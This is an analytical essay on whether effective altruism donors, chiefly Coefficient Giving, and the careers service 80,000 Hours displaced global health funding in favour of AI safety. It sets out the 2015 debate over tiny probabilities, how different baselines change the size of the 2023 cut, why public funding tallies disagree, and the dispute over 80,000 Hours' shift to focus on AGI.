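# Was it a mistake to move money from global health to AI? The objections and how to test them

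## The dispute over moving money from global health to AI

Since about 2015, some donors, foundations and career advisers have moved money and people from health programmes in poor countries to work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, partly because they expect very powerful AI soon. Global health advocates, people who distrust that forecast, and philosophers who reject the ethics behind the move have called it a mistake.

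Most of the argument has taken place in and around effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how time and money can do the most good (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). One of its roots is a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) repeats the essay's central example, that anyone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond would wade in, even though it would ruin their shoes. He argues that people in rich countries are in the same position every day, because cheap health programmes can save children far away. The interest in AI grew out of the same kind of calculation. Members ask how many people a cause helps, whether anyone else is working on it, whether the work would happen anyway, and whether it holds up when tested (Olvera, 2026, *Effective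 Altruism is about asking questions*). Asking these questions led some members to bed nets and others to AI, and some moved from bed nets to AI.

### What a donor compares

Global health giving means donations for health programmes in poor countries, such as bed nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and vaccination. According to GiveWell (2026), over four million children a year die before the age of five in poor and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes. GiveWell is a US charity evaluator that recommends health and poverty programmes by estimated benefit per dollar.

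People argue about this giving in terms of the cost per life saved, which is the money a programme needs to prevent one death. This is far more than the price of a net, because most children who sleep under a net would have lived without it. In 2020, GiveWell estimated that a $7.2 million grant for Guinea would provide 1.6 million nets and save about 1,700 lives, or one life for roughly 940 nets. GiveWell put the cost at about $4,500 a life, slightly more than the rounded totals give.

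The round figure people quote most for the cost of saving a life is $5,000. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives averages for money directed in 2022–2024 of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash payments that encourage vaccination and $5,500 for nets. These are model estimates, and GiveWell expects the cost to rise over time. Dividing the money GiveWell directed in its 2025 reporting year by its estimate of the lives that money will save is not a valid way to calculate the cost per life, even though the result is just under $5,000. The $427 million directed covers all the grants, while the estimate of 86,000 lives covers only those that had reducing mortality as a main aim.

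Every funder also has a funding bar, the lowest estimated benefit per dollar at which it will still make a grant. A funder whose bar is $5,000 per life saved will turn down a sound programme that costs $8,000 per life.

AI safety, the other cause in the comparison, consists of research, policy work and training meant to prevent disasters from advanced AI. Most of the people Olvera knows in the field work on narrow problems such as cybersecurity, export controls on computer chips, or finding out when AI models break. Donors to the field worry mainly about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI timelines are forecasts of when it will arrive, and a short timeline is one that predicts it within about ten years. A timeline gets shorter as years pass, even if the predicted date stays the same. *A response to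 Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey 2015) cited surveys in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI, a related milestone, by some date between 2035 and 2050. The start of that range, twenty years away at the time, is now nine years away.

The worst outcome these donors fear is that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The risk of this is called an existential risk. A giant asteroid is the textbook example, and its yearly probability is unusually easy to estimate because astronomers can use the record of past impacts, whereas there is no such record for AI.

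Donors compare the risk of a rare catastrophe with a steady toll of preventable deaths by using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant that is certain to save two lives has an expected value of two lives. A grant with a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of ten, although it will most likely save nobody.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority; the strong version makes it the main one. In the asteroid example, most people would count the eight billion people who might die. A longtermist would also count everyone who would have been born afterwards, a number that can be large enough to outweigh everything else. According to an account of the movement in the student magazine 34th Street (2026), this makes global poverty "a rounding error" compared with human extinction.

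### Why a nearer date might move a donor

None of these ideas requires the danger to be close. A longtermist could fund AI safety while expecting transformative AI in a century. A short timeline adds three considerations. The danger threatens people now alive as well as their descendants. There is less time to act, so money held back for a decade may be spent too late to affect the decisions that matter. Slow programmes may also produce their benefits too late. If AI remakes the economy in eight years, a donor has reason to doubt a schooling project whose benefits appear when today's six-year-olds start work.

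How much these considerations matter varies a lot between programmes. A child who takes malaria medicine this season benefits this season, whatever happens in 2035. Urgency can also weaken the case for funding AI safety, because researchers take years to train, and if the date is close enough, new money won't produce useful work in time.

If powerful AI is far off, early safety work may be of little use. In 2015 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, imagined Alan Turing trying to solve a hard problem of modern computing in 1945 and being able to suggest only locking the punch cards in a box. Early work on AI safety might look just as quaint, but Alexander thought it was worth starting anyway, given the stakes. A donor who wasn't persuaded in 2015 because it seemed too early for useful work could consistently decide to fund AI safety later, once there were powerful systems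 to study.

### Separate budgets for separate outlooks

One problem with putting every cause on a single scale of expected value is that longtermist causes can take the whole budget even when the funder thinks longtermism is probably wrong. If the funder gives longtermism a one in ten chance of being correct, the astronomical value of its causes is divided by only ten and still exceeds that of every other cause.

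Worldview diversification is a rule for avoiding this. The funder divides the money between moral outlooks that seem plausible, then looks for the best grants within each share. With $100 million, a funder might give $60 million to the outlook that puts people alive today first and $40 million to the one that puts the long-run future first. Bed nets would then compete with vaccines for the first share, and AI safety would compete with pandemic prevention for the second. The rule hedges against moral error. It also has a practical advantage, because the best opportunities in any field run out, and the last million dollars in one field often does less than the first million in another.

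The best-known user of the rule is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is a large funder of both AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations. Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have just committed a further $3.5 billion to those recommendations. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is Coefficient Giving's largest source of money.

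Under strict separation, a new AI forecast can change how the funder divides the $40 million for AI, but it doesn't affect the $60 million for global health. The rule does not fix the size of the shares, though. If the forecasts lead the funder to give AI $60 million and global health $40 million, global health has lost $20 million, and each share can still look well spent by its own standard. Anyone investigating such a funder therefore needs to know how it set the shares and when it changed them.

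### The 2015 article and the replies

The objection entered public debate in August 2015. Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, had attended the movement's global conference on a Google campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews worried that a movement that had mostly fought global poverty was turning towards computer science research meant to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees had told Matthews that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews also suspected self-interest, because the people who had concluded that the world most needed computer science were themselves computer scientists.

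The article's most lasting argument is about very small probabilities. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes it at length. Matthews started from an estimate by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could hold 10⁵² human lives of a hundred years each, if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate brains in computers. If a $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at the time the main charity working on AI risk, cuts the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves an expected 10³⁵ lives, and no other charity comes close. If it cuts the chance by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, it saves less than a trillionth of one life. The argument for the donation depends on telling these two cases apart, and Matthews did not believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to do so.

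At $5,000 a life, $1,000 spent on malaria saves about 0.2 of a life. To match that, the gift to MIRI has to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.2 divided by 10⁵², or 2 × 10⁻⁵³. Nobody has evidence precise enough to detect a change that small.

Matthews added a parable, which Ball excerpts in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021). A wizard says that humanity will die out unless you pay $10 for a spell. You are almost certain that the wizard is lying, but if enough future lives are at stake, paying has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and an argument that requires you to pay the wizard contains a mistake.

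Alexander answered that nobody can seriously hold a probability as low as 10⁻⁶⁶ about a charity. For comparison, he calculated the probability that, on the day of a tied presidential election, a tornado picks up an AI researcher who is carrying a second winning lottery ticket in a row, a meteorite strikes the researcher in mid-air, and terrorists blow up the building underneath. The result was about 10⁻⁶⁵, so anyone who assigns 10⁻⁶⁶ to MIRI is rating it as less likely to help than all of those events are to happen together.

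Carey replied that Matthews had given reasons to be unsure whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and whether AI might remain a mere tool. Carey argued that such uncertainty should move an estimate towards even odds, and that it doesn't support a probability with dozens of zeroes after the decimal point. In Carey's view, Matthews had offered nothing to show that the odds of useful safety research were below one in a hundred. Carey also quoted a comparison by Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference, with volunteering on a US presidential campaign. Nobody calls that a mugging, although a volunteer's chance of swinging the result is between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

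A commenter on Carey's post defended Matthews, saying that the two figures were only samples from a range whose lower end nobody knows. Some of that range is negative, the commenter added, because safety research might speed up dangerous AI. Carey replied that a spread of possible probabilities reduces to a single probability. For example, someone who thinks 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁶ equally likely to be right should act on their average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, because the smaller figure adds almost nothing. Even giving the larger figure a one-in-a-billion chance of being right results in 10⁻²⁶, which is far above break-even.

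This defeats Matthews's argument as stated, but the same reasoning supports the wizard, since even a slight belief in a big effect is enough when 10⁵² lives are at stake. Carey's stronger point is that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. If a programme of work has a chance of helping closer to that of an election campaign, ordinary numbers of lives are enough to justify it. The reader's remark about harm also applies, because a donor who doesn't know how small the probability is still needs to know whether the work is more likely to help or harm.

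Matthews was right about what people said in Mountain View. The same reader had been there and had also heard the astronomical argument. Carey objected that MIRI had disowned the argument years earlier, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had devised Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice to donors.

In Slate Star Codex's *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander answered the charge that AI was taking over the movement by citing a survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had donated to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Global poverty ranked first among their concerns and AI fifth, even though websites about AI risk had publicised the survey most effectively, which probably inflated the interest in AI. The AI risk field was also tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives budgets of about $1 million a year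 each for MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A commenter pointed out that Matthews had written that the movement was *becoming* more about AI, a trend that a single survey cannot measure.

### Three claims that people run together

Matthews's article contained three complaints, and critics have often voiced them in one breath since. As premises they come apart:

1. Displacement: some of the money and staff now in AI would have stayed in global health but for AI forecasts.
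2. Poor forecasts: predictions about AI have too bad a record to justify moving anything.
3. Wrong trade: nobody should let people die now for the sake of uncertain benefits to people in the future.

Any one of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. If a foundation cut its malaria budget to fund AI safety, relying on sound forecasts, and averted a disaster that would have killed the same children ten years later, the decision may have been right even though it displaced health funding. If a software engineer who had never given to charity read an alarming forecast and gave $1 million to an AI institute, and the forecast was worthless, the money was probably wasted, but no health programme lost funding. Critics who say the engineer *should* have bought bed nets are expressing a view about priorities, not giving evidence of displacement. The trade might also be wrong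 in principle and the forecasts excellent, but the objection would have no practical bearing if every funder kept its health budget intact.

A critic therefore needs to show displacement and at least one of the other two to establish that the reallocation harmed global health without justification. Poor forecasts alone show only that the AI money was badly spent.

Different people make each claim. Displacement mainly concerns global health advocates, as it did Matthews in 2015. Matthews has since changed his mind about the AI side, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, disputes the displacement account. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Robinson grants that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but says that global health has received much more money for many years.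 Even if both points are true, some displacement could have happened, because global health's budget could be larger than AI safety's and still smaller than it would otherwise have been.

Some sceptics question the claim about forecasts. One commenter on Carey's post wrote that predictions of human-level AI had been "wildly inaccurate" and that surveys of researchers therefore proved little. The commenter had seen good arguments that a superintelligent machine would be bad for humanity, but mainly doubted that one was likely or that anyone could change the outcome. Others reject the danger outright. Scribner reports that President Trump called it a hoax in September 2026. Singer points out that the same administration made devastating cuts to foreign aid, so Trump was not making a case for global health.

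Critics of longtermism, among them the philosopher Émile Torres, make the claim about the trade. They can accept that AI is dangerous, because they object to how much weight longtermists give to people who do not yet exist. Carey replied in 2015, with an argument borrowed from Yudkowsky, that the weight can be modest. If each of the next dozen generations counts for a tenth as much as the present one, together they count for 1.2 times as much as everyone now alive. This argument has little force for someone who gives possible people no weight, or who doubts that a donation today can protect the twelfth generation.

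Singer has argued for aid to the poor for half a century and now also defends those who work on AI safety, so the dispute is not simply between supporters of global health and supporters of AI work.

Someone judging a particular decision can start by checking what money moved, why it moved, and what global health lost as a result. If the AI spending didn't displace global health spending, the most serious objection fails. They can then look at the record of AI forecasts and what the spending on AI achieved. Next, they can consider the moral question, first counting future people and then counting only people alive today, because if the danger is near enough, they may not need to settle the dispute about future generations. Finally, they can ask whether short timelines, if they accept them, weaken the case for global health at all.

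## Finding out what moved from global health to AI, and why

A health budget can shrink while an AI budget grows without either change causing the other. Testing whether AI funding displaced health funding therefore requires comparing what a funder did with what it would otherwise have done. This involves choosing a baseline for health spending, finding grant records complete enough to compare with it, and working out what caused any difference. People who argue about the money have often made different choices at one of these steps without noticing.

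Coefficient Giving is the obvious funder to examine because it funds both causes and has published its reasons for most of its large changes in funding.

### One cut against four baselines

In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Alexander Berger (2021), now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million in 2020. The tentative plan for 2022 was $500 million, but in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) cut this to $350 million because the stock market had fallen. In October 2023, Berger and Oehlsen committed $300 million in total for 2023 to 2025.

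GiveWell (2025) had not expected the support to continue after that. But in December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for 2026, and seven months later it raised the amount to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

How much global health lost in the middle years depends on the rate that the funder would otherwise have kept up:

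| Baseline | Yearly rate | 2023–25 (actual: $300m) | 2023–26 (actual: $1.3bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 commitment | $100m | no gap | $900m above |
| 2021 commitment | $300m | $600m below | $100m above |
| 2022 commitment | $350m | $750m below | $100m below |
| Dropped plan for 2022 | $500m | $1.2bn below | $700m below |

Berger and Oehlsen used 2020 as their baseline and wrote that the new commitment returned annual support to that level. The comparison is accurate but makes the funder look better, because it skips two years in which support had more than tripled. Meanwhile, GiveWell had built up its research team. According to GiveWell (2023), it scaled up in 2021 because it thought it might be raising $1 billion a year by 2025.

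The $500 million row makes the critic's case look stronger than it is. That plan was tentative, and the funder dropped it for financial reasons before reconsidering how to split money between causes. The funder's plans also change quickly. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Within months, the funder was on course to nearly triple its AI giving.

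The 2022 rate is the most reasonable starting point, since it is what the funder committed in the last year before it changed its mind about the split. But the resulting $750 million is not an estimate of displacement. Other things changed after 2022, and global health would have lost some of that money anyway. Displacement could also be larger than $750 million, because the health budget might have kept growing past $350 million if nobody had worried about AI.

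Over the four years to 2026, the shortfall against the 2022 rate shrinks to $100 million, so nearly all the money came back. But a net that arrives in 2026 can't help a child who died of malaria in 2024. The late money helps different children, so the effects of the three lean years should be assessed separately.

Grant dates can also mislead, because GiveWell may turn money into grants a year or more after Coefficient Giving commits it. In 2023, the year of the cut, Coefficient Giving made the two largest grants in its history, both on GiveWell's recommendation, totalling $129 million for malaria medicine and vitamin A. Sorting grants by date would make 2023 look like a very good year. The delay matters for 2026 too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) predicts that its grants from all donors together will approach or exceed $1 billion this year.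 Other donors will supply part of that, so some of Coefficient Giving's billion will probably reach programmes after 2026.

### The reasons for the 2023 cut

GiveWell told its donors that support from Coefficient Giving was falling because the funder had less to spend on health and wellbeing. This was partly because its assets had shrunk and partly because of "a shift in strategy toward opportunities in other areas". Coefficient Giving had already committed roughly 75% of its expected in-house spending on health and wellbeing for 2024 to particular programmes, which left little for GiveWell. It was also setting a funding bar that might turn out slightly higher than GiveWell's, but its opinion of GiveWell's recommendations had not changed.

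This list does not mention AI separately, but AI is an unspecified part of the shift in strategy. The question is how much of the cut that shift explains.

The fall in the funder's assets explains less of the cut in its GiveWell funding than one would expect. In July 2022, when the funder settled on $350 million for the year, its available assets were down about 40% from the end of 2021. In October 2023, when it settled on $100 million a year, they were down about a third from the end of 2021. So the funder was slightly richer when it made the cut than when it made its record commitment. Its assets had fallen further in between. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, puts the fall over the whole of 2022 at roughly half, and the experience may well have made the funder more cautious. But most of the loss had already happened when the funder chose the higher figure, so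 lost wealth alone can't account for a drop of more than two-thirds, and something else had also changed.

Some of the money GiveWell lost may have gone to causes unrelated to AI. Since 2019, Coefficient Giving had been looking for health and wellbeing work with more leverage than delivering nets or pills, and it had started programmes on South Asian air quality, foreign aid policy, innovation policy and health research. Their money came from the same portfolio as GiveWell's. The funder planned to keep up or increase its spending on in-house programmes like these while it cut GiveWell's funding, and Berger and Oehlsen expected the portfolio as a whole to stay at roughly its 2021 level. If it did, some of the money GiveWell lost went to vaccines and clean air. Some may also have gone to farm animals and American housing, which the funder also counts as "health and wellbeing".

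GiveWell's success with other donors was also a reason for Coefficient Giving to give it less. GiveWell had projected that it would raise $421 million from those donors in 2024, enough to pay for its best opportunities without Coefficient Giving's help, but it raised $307 million.

All of these pressures raised Coefficient Giving's funding bar, the score a grant must reach to be funded. A grant scores 1,000 if each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The bar rose from between 1,100 and 1,200 in July 2022 to slightly over 2,000 in 2023. To meet the 2023 bar, a grant had to buy a year of healthy life for about $50.

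A higher bar hurts GiveWell more than most organizations because many of its grants score close to the bar. Berger and Favaloro illustrated this with an invented example. The first $10 million for a bed net charity might score 1,100 and the next $10 million 1,000, since the charity can move on to a district with slightly less malaria. A charity that researches malaria treatments might score 2,000 on its first $10 million and 500 on its second, because it runs out of specialists to hire. If the bar moves from 950 to 1,050, the bed net charity loses its second $10 million and the research charity's funding stays the same.

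A modest transfer out of the health portfolio, for whatever reason, can cause a large cut to GiveWell's funding while barely affecting the funder's other health programmes. We therefore can't divide the cut among its causes by saying, for example, that AI was a third of the reason and so took a third of the $750 million.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving expected its bar to be up to 30% higher than GiveWell's, a comparison that required converting GiveWell's units into its own. By December 2025, it had concluded that the conversion was inaccurate. When researchers from both organisations scored a new sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's, compared with 1.27 times in 2022. GiveWell was much more sceptical about grants for policy work and research. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gave both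 sides equal weight, corrected the share of GiveWell's benefits that comes from better health, and rated GiveWell's recommendations 44% more favourably than before. This suggests that the funder had undervalued GiveWell in 2023 relative to its own health programmes, and that part of the cut may have been a mistake unrelated to AI.

### How much of the cut was due to AI

The funder began reviewing how it split money between causes in the autumn of 2022. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that until then about 70% had gone to health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist work, which had been limited mainly by a shortage of good projects. That shortage was easing just as the funder's assets fell, so the two sides were competing for money much more directly. The review ended with a plan to roughly double spending on global catastrophic risks, mainly AI and pandemics, over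 the next few years, if the funder could find good enough grants. Staff made the recommendation, but the money belongs to Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who have the final say.

Berger's 2024 account gives separate reasons for moving money in that direction. One is that many health grants are close to the funding bar, which makes them the natural place to save when money is short. Another is the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving had expected FTX's Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to the field. After the collapse, Coefficient Giving cut its estimate of the field's future funding by more than half.

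By default, the funder assumes logarithmic returns, which means the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already there. Halving the expected money doubles the value of the next dollar. After FTX failed, a grant for AI safety or pandemic prevention looked more than twice as good as before, although nothing about AI or viruses had changed.

Whether this counts as displacement depends on what the critic claims. The funding gap came from FTX's bankruptcy, not from an AI forecast, but only a funder that already took the danger from AI seriously would have thought the gap worth filling. Without AI forecasts, it would have had no such reason to move money to AI, so the AI part of this money was displaced. The FTX episode doesn't support the narrower claim that *new and shorter* timelines took the money from global health.

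Berger also gives reasons specific to AI. Public attention had made the risks less neglected, but few other philanthropists were funding work on them. Grants could achieve more because governments had started to pass laws and set up safety institutes. Berger personally had also come to expect "more transformative outcomes from AI", and so rated the problem as more important.

Berger, who ran the organisation when it cut GiveWell's money, does not seem, from the published accounts, to have been acting on a belief that transformative AI was a few years away. In the same post, Berger expects AI to have a vast effect on society "over the next few decades". The 2026 letter is stronger evidence. In it, Berger describes starting each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and being struck by how much more accurate the people with short timelines had been. Some colleagues, though,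 had expected fast progress all along, and their views presumably helped to shape the AI programme from 2015 onwards.

The AI budget at the time was also too small to have absorbed all the missing money. Berger writes that grants for catastrophic risks had not increased much in 2023, because the expansion that year was mostly in staff. For 2024, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations) at $168 million. GiveWell was getting $250 million a year less than in 2022, so even if all of that AI money had come out of GiveWell's share, about $80 million would have gone elsewhere.

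Comparing the two budgets year by year can show that money did not move directly from global health to AI, but it can't rule out that the funder held money back for AI. A foundation can save, and Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give away virtually all their wealth within their lifetimes, so a dollar they didn't spend on nets in 2024 was still available to spend on AI in 2026.

Work on catastrophic risks therefore probably displaced some global health funding, since the funder names its move towards those risks as one reason for the change. The amount is unknown, but $750 million is far too high an estimate unless the new health programmes, GiveWell's other donors and the caution that followed 2022 explain none of that sum. There is little evidence that short AI timelines drove the displacement.

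### The year both budgets grew

In 2025 and 2026, the funder's stated reasons do include timelines. The same AI commitments came to $351 million in 2025, and the funder expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking explains the urgency by saying that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and that the grantmaker's own timelines have shortened too. The funder also expects many new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well.

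Health money rose at the same time, so this is not a clear case of displacement by AI timelines. Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell from $100 million a year to $1 billion, mainly because it expects more money from Good Ventures and other donors in the future. If others will pay for nets in 2028, it makes sense for the funder to spend more of its own money now, while the cheapest ways to save lives are still unfunded. Rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason to spend health money sooner. To make room for the extra grants, the funder lowered its bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000.

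AI may also have helped global health by increasing philanthropy. The CEO's letter says that the AI boom "seems poised to drive a surge of new philanthropy", and Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counts Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, among the newly wealthy people who promised years ago to give away a tenth of their income. An analyst who groups all of AI's effects together will confuse a forecast about AI that draws money away from health with a stock market boom that brings money in.

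The expected donations may not arrive. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving describes them as the product of three uncertain numbers: the future value of some very volatile assets, the share of that value people will give away soon, and the share of that giving that will go to health and wellbeing. It called the 2026 increase a one-off surge, but later that year Reid announced a further $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. That averages $1.75 billion a year, which is more than the 2026 surge.

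Global health might have received even more without AI, since the March letter says the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". But a critic who claims this now has to show that global health would have received more than $1 billion a year, and nothing in the funder's history supports a baseline that high. Some people in the movement have the opposite complaint. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dalva called the billion for GiveWell a bad decision, arguing that money for AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do more good over ten years.

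### Why public tallies disagree

Most people who argue about this have seen a total in an article or a chart on a forum but have not read the funder's announcements. Such totals and charts can be wrong in several ways.

In November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* reported that, of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, "overwhelmingly in AI safety", and about $150 million went to global health and development. The article argues that the movement now mostly pays for its own members' projects, and that AI safety work achieves little.

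The funder puts its total for 2025 at over $1 billion. *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that it approved more than $400 million in grants for people and farm animals. Lucas Moore, who compiles figures for the charity Giving What We Can, attributes roughly 50% of the funder's billion to catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animals.

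Half a billion dollars for catastrophic risks is close to Jacobin's figure, but the global health figures differ. For global health, 35% of $1 billion is about $350 million, more than twice Jacobin's $150 million. Missing grants probably explain part of the difference. Jacobin links to a database described by Foerster (2026), in *EA Grants Database*, which collects what funders have published, and funders often publish late. When the site opened in February 2026, a user noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages did. Foerster fixed that fault. The rest of the difference may come from how grants are labelled, because a tuberculosis trial or a campaign against lead poisoning could be classed under "global health and development", "science" or something else.

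"Overwhelmingly" is also a little strong. The funder committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, a bit over 70% of Jacobin's long-term total, and $65 million to biosecurity.

On either count, Coefficient Giving spent more on catastrophic risks than on global health in 2025, so Jacobin has the direction right. But showing that money moved requires a comparison with earlier years. Coefficient Giving gave a little over $650 million in 2022. If the 70/30 split that Berger reported for the years through 2022 also held in that year, about $455 million went to health and wellbeing and about $195 million to longtermist causes. Moore's shares for 2025 give about $450 million for health and animals together and $500 million for catastrophic risks. These numbers are rough, and the 2022 split may have leaned further towards longtermist work than the average did, but they suggest that health and wellbeing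 funding stayed flat in dollars and fell after inflation, while almost all the growth went to catastrophic risks. GiveWell's part of the health and wellbeing funding shrank even in dollars.

Moore estimates that all effective giving organisations, including Coefficient Giving, moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024, and that about half went to global health and 30% to catastrophic risks. Outside Coefficient Giving, the health share rose from about 60% to 70%, or from roughly $325 million to $690 million by Moore's rounded totals. The United States was cutting foreign aid at the time, which may have prompted some of the new donations, though Moore is unsure how many. These figures fit Zachary Robinson's point that global health has received more money than AI safety for many years. They also show that one donor can leave global health while many others start giving to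 it.

*Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025) is the clearest example of the trouble with incomplete records. It combines the grant databases of GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and two smaller funders with summary figures from an animal charity evaluator, removes duplicate grants, and adjusts for inflation. Records for 2025 were incomplete, so Rubens scaled them up, for instance by doubling GiveWell's grants from the first half of the year. Rubens found that total funding had declined steadily since 2022, and that a squeeze on global health to pay for AI was "really taking effect this year".

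Readers then supplied missing figures. One pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than the tally showed. Another had found signs that Coefficient Giving's public database omitted as much as half of its spending on catastrophic risks that year. Rubens added these figures and two more funders, and withdrew some of the original observations. In the new chart, total funding was no longer falling, and GiveWell's funding was steady, though it was not growing as fast as the rest. Global health's share of the total had still slipped, but the amount it received had not collapsed.

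Two readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same rows. Between 2022 and 2024, funding fell by 9% for global health and by 13% for longtermist work, so one reader concluded that global health had held up better. The other replied that global health had lost more dollars because it started from a much larger sum. Both were right, since one was comparing percentages and the other dollars, and anyone quoting such a comparison should say which it uses.

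Estimates of growth in AI safety funding also depend on which grants are counted. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants roughly tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The wider category that includes security and fieldbuilding roughly doubled, from $168 million to $351 million. Comparing the 2024 figure for technical grants with the 2025 figure for the wider category would wrongly show a nearly eightfold increase.

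### Careers and advice

Money is easier to trace than career changes. The best-documented change in career advice came from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that do good and whose website introduced many people to effective altruism. *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced in March 2025 that the organisation would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Internally, 80,000 Hours defines AGI as a system at least as good as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

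The main reason given here, unlike in the 2023 budget cut, is that AGI might arrive soon. Bowerman, the chief executive, wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The post cites public forecasts, an analysis of how far AI companies could keep scaling up their models, and the opinions of people inside those companies. It adds that there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed, and that 80,000 Hours was well placed to direct people into that work.

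80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but would feature those on topics other than AI less. It stopped nearly all research into careers unrelated to AI and became more selective about including them on its job board. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in it.

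Nick Laing, who works in global health, was among the first to object. Laing thought the announcement was insensitive to people working on health and animal welfare, and said it left out the most obvious downsides. Until then, Laing had recommended 80,000 Hours to anyone thinking about a career, despite finding it a bit too keen on AI. Now that everything it offered led to AI, Laing felt that sending an undecided student there was "a bit of a bait and switch". An organiser of a student group at the University of Chicago expected to stop referring new members for the same reason. Laing said the other careers services were much smaller.

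A commenter called Rockwell thought 80,000 Hours' new direction was valuable but wanted it under another name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building its reputation and search ranking, and Rockwell argued that small new projects could not replace a general careers service with that reach. In Rockwell's view, an AI careers service could have started as a separate organisation while 80,000 Hours continued in a leaner form.

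Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours answered that the staff had considered a separate website and might still build one. The harder decision, Fenwick said, was what to do with their existing team and website, neither of which reflected how urgent they now thought AI was. Fenwick added that work to reduce present suffering remained "incredibly valuable", and that the organisation was only deciding where its own next efforts would do most good. Bowerman apologised for the hurt, mentioned having come to effective altruism through global health, and said 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to recruit for the movement. Laing welcomed the reply but pointed out that 80,000 Hours does recruit for the movement, even if that is not its purpose.

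I find the defence strongest on honesty. As another commenter, Neel Nanda, argued, if the advisers believe AI matters most, a student is better off knowing it. The defence is weaker against the alternative Rockwell proposed, because urgency explains why 80,000 Hours wanted an AI service quickly but not why the general one had to stop growing.

In the same discussion, a commenter called zdgroff, who works on AI full-time but was still disappointed by the change, cited the movement's own survey. According to the survey, existential risk is not the top cause of most people who call themselves effective altruists, and about 30% say they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours accepted that the change might shrink the audience, but thought it could still do more good overall because some careers achieve so much more than others.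 Koehler also hoped that the urgency would attract older people whom the previous message had not reached.

These figures show that 80,000 Hours moved away from what most members ranked first, but not how many people moved with it. Someone who ranks global poverty first may still take a job in AI, and the survey can't include students who would have joined through global health but never did.

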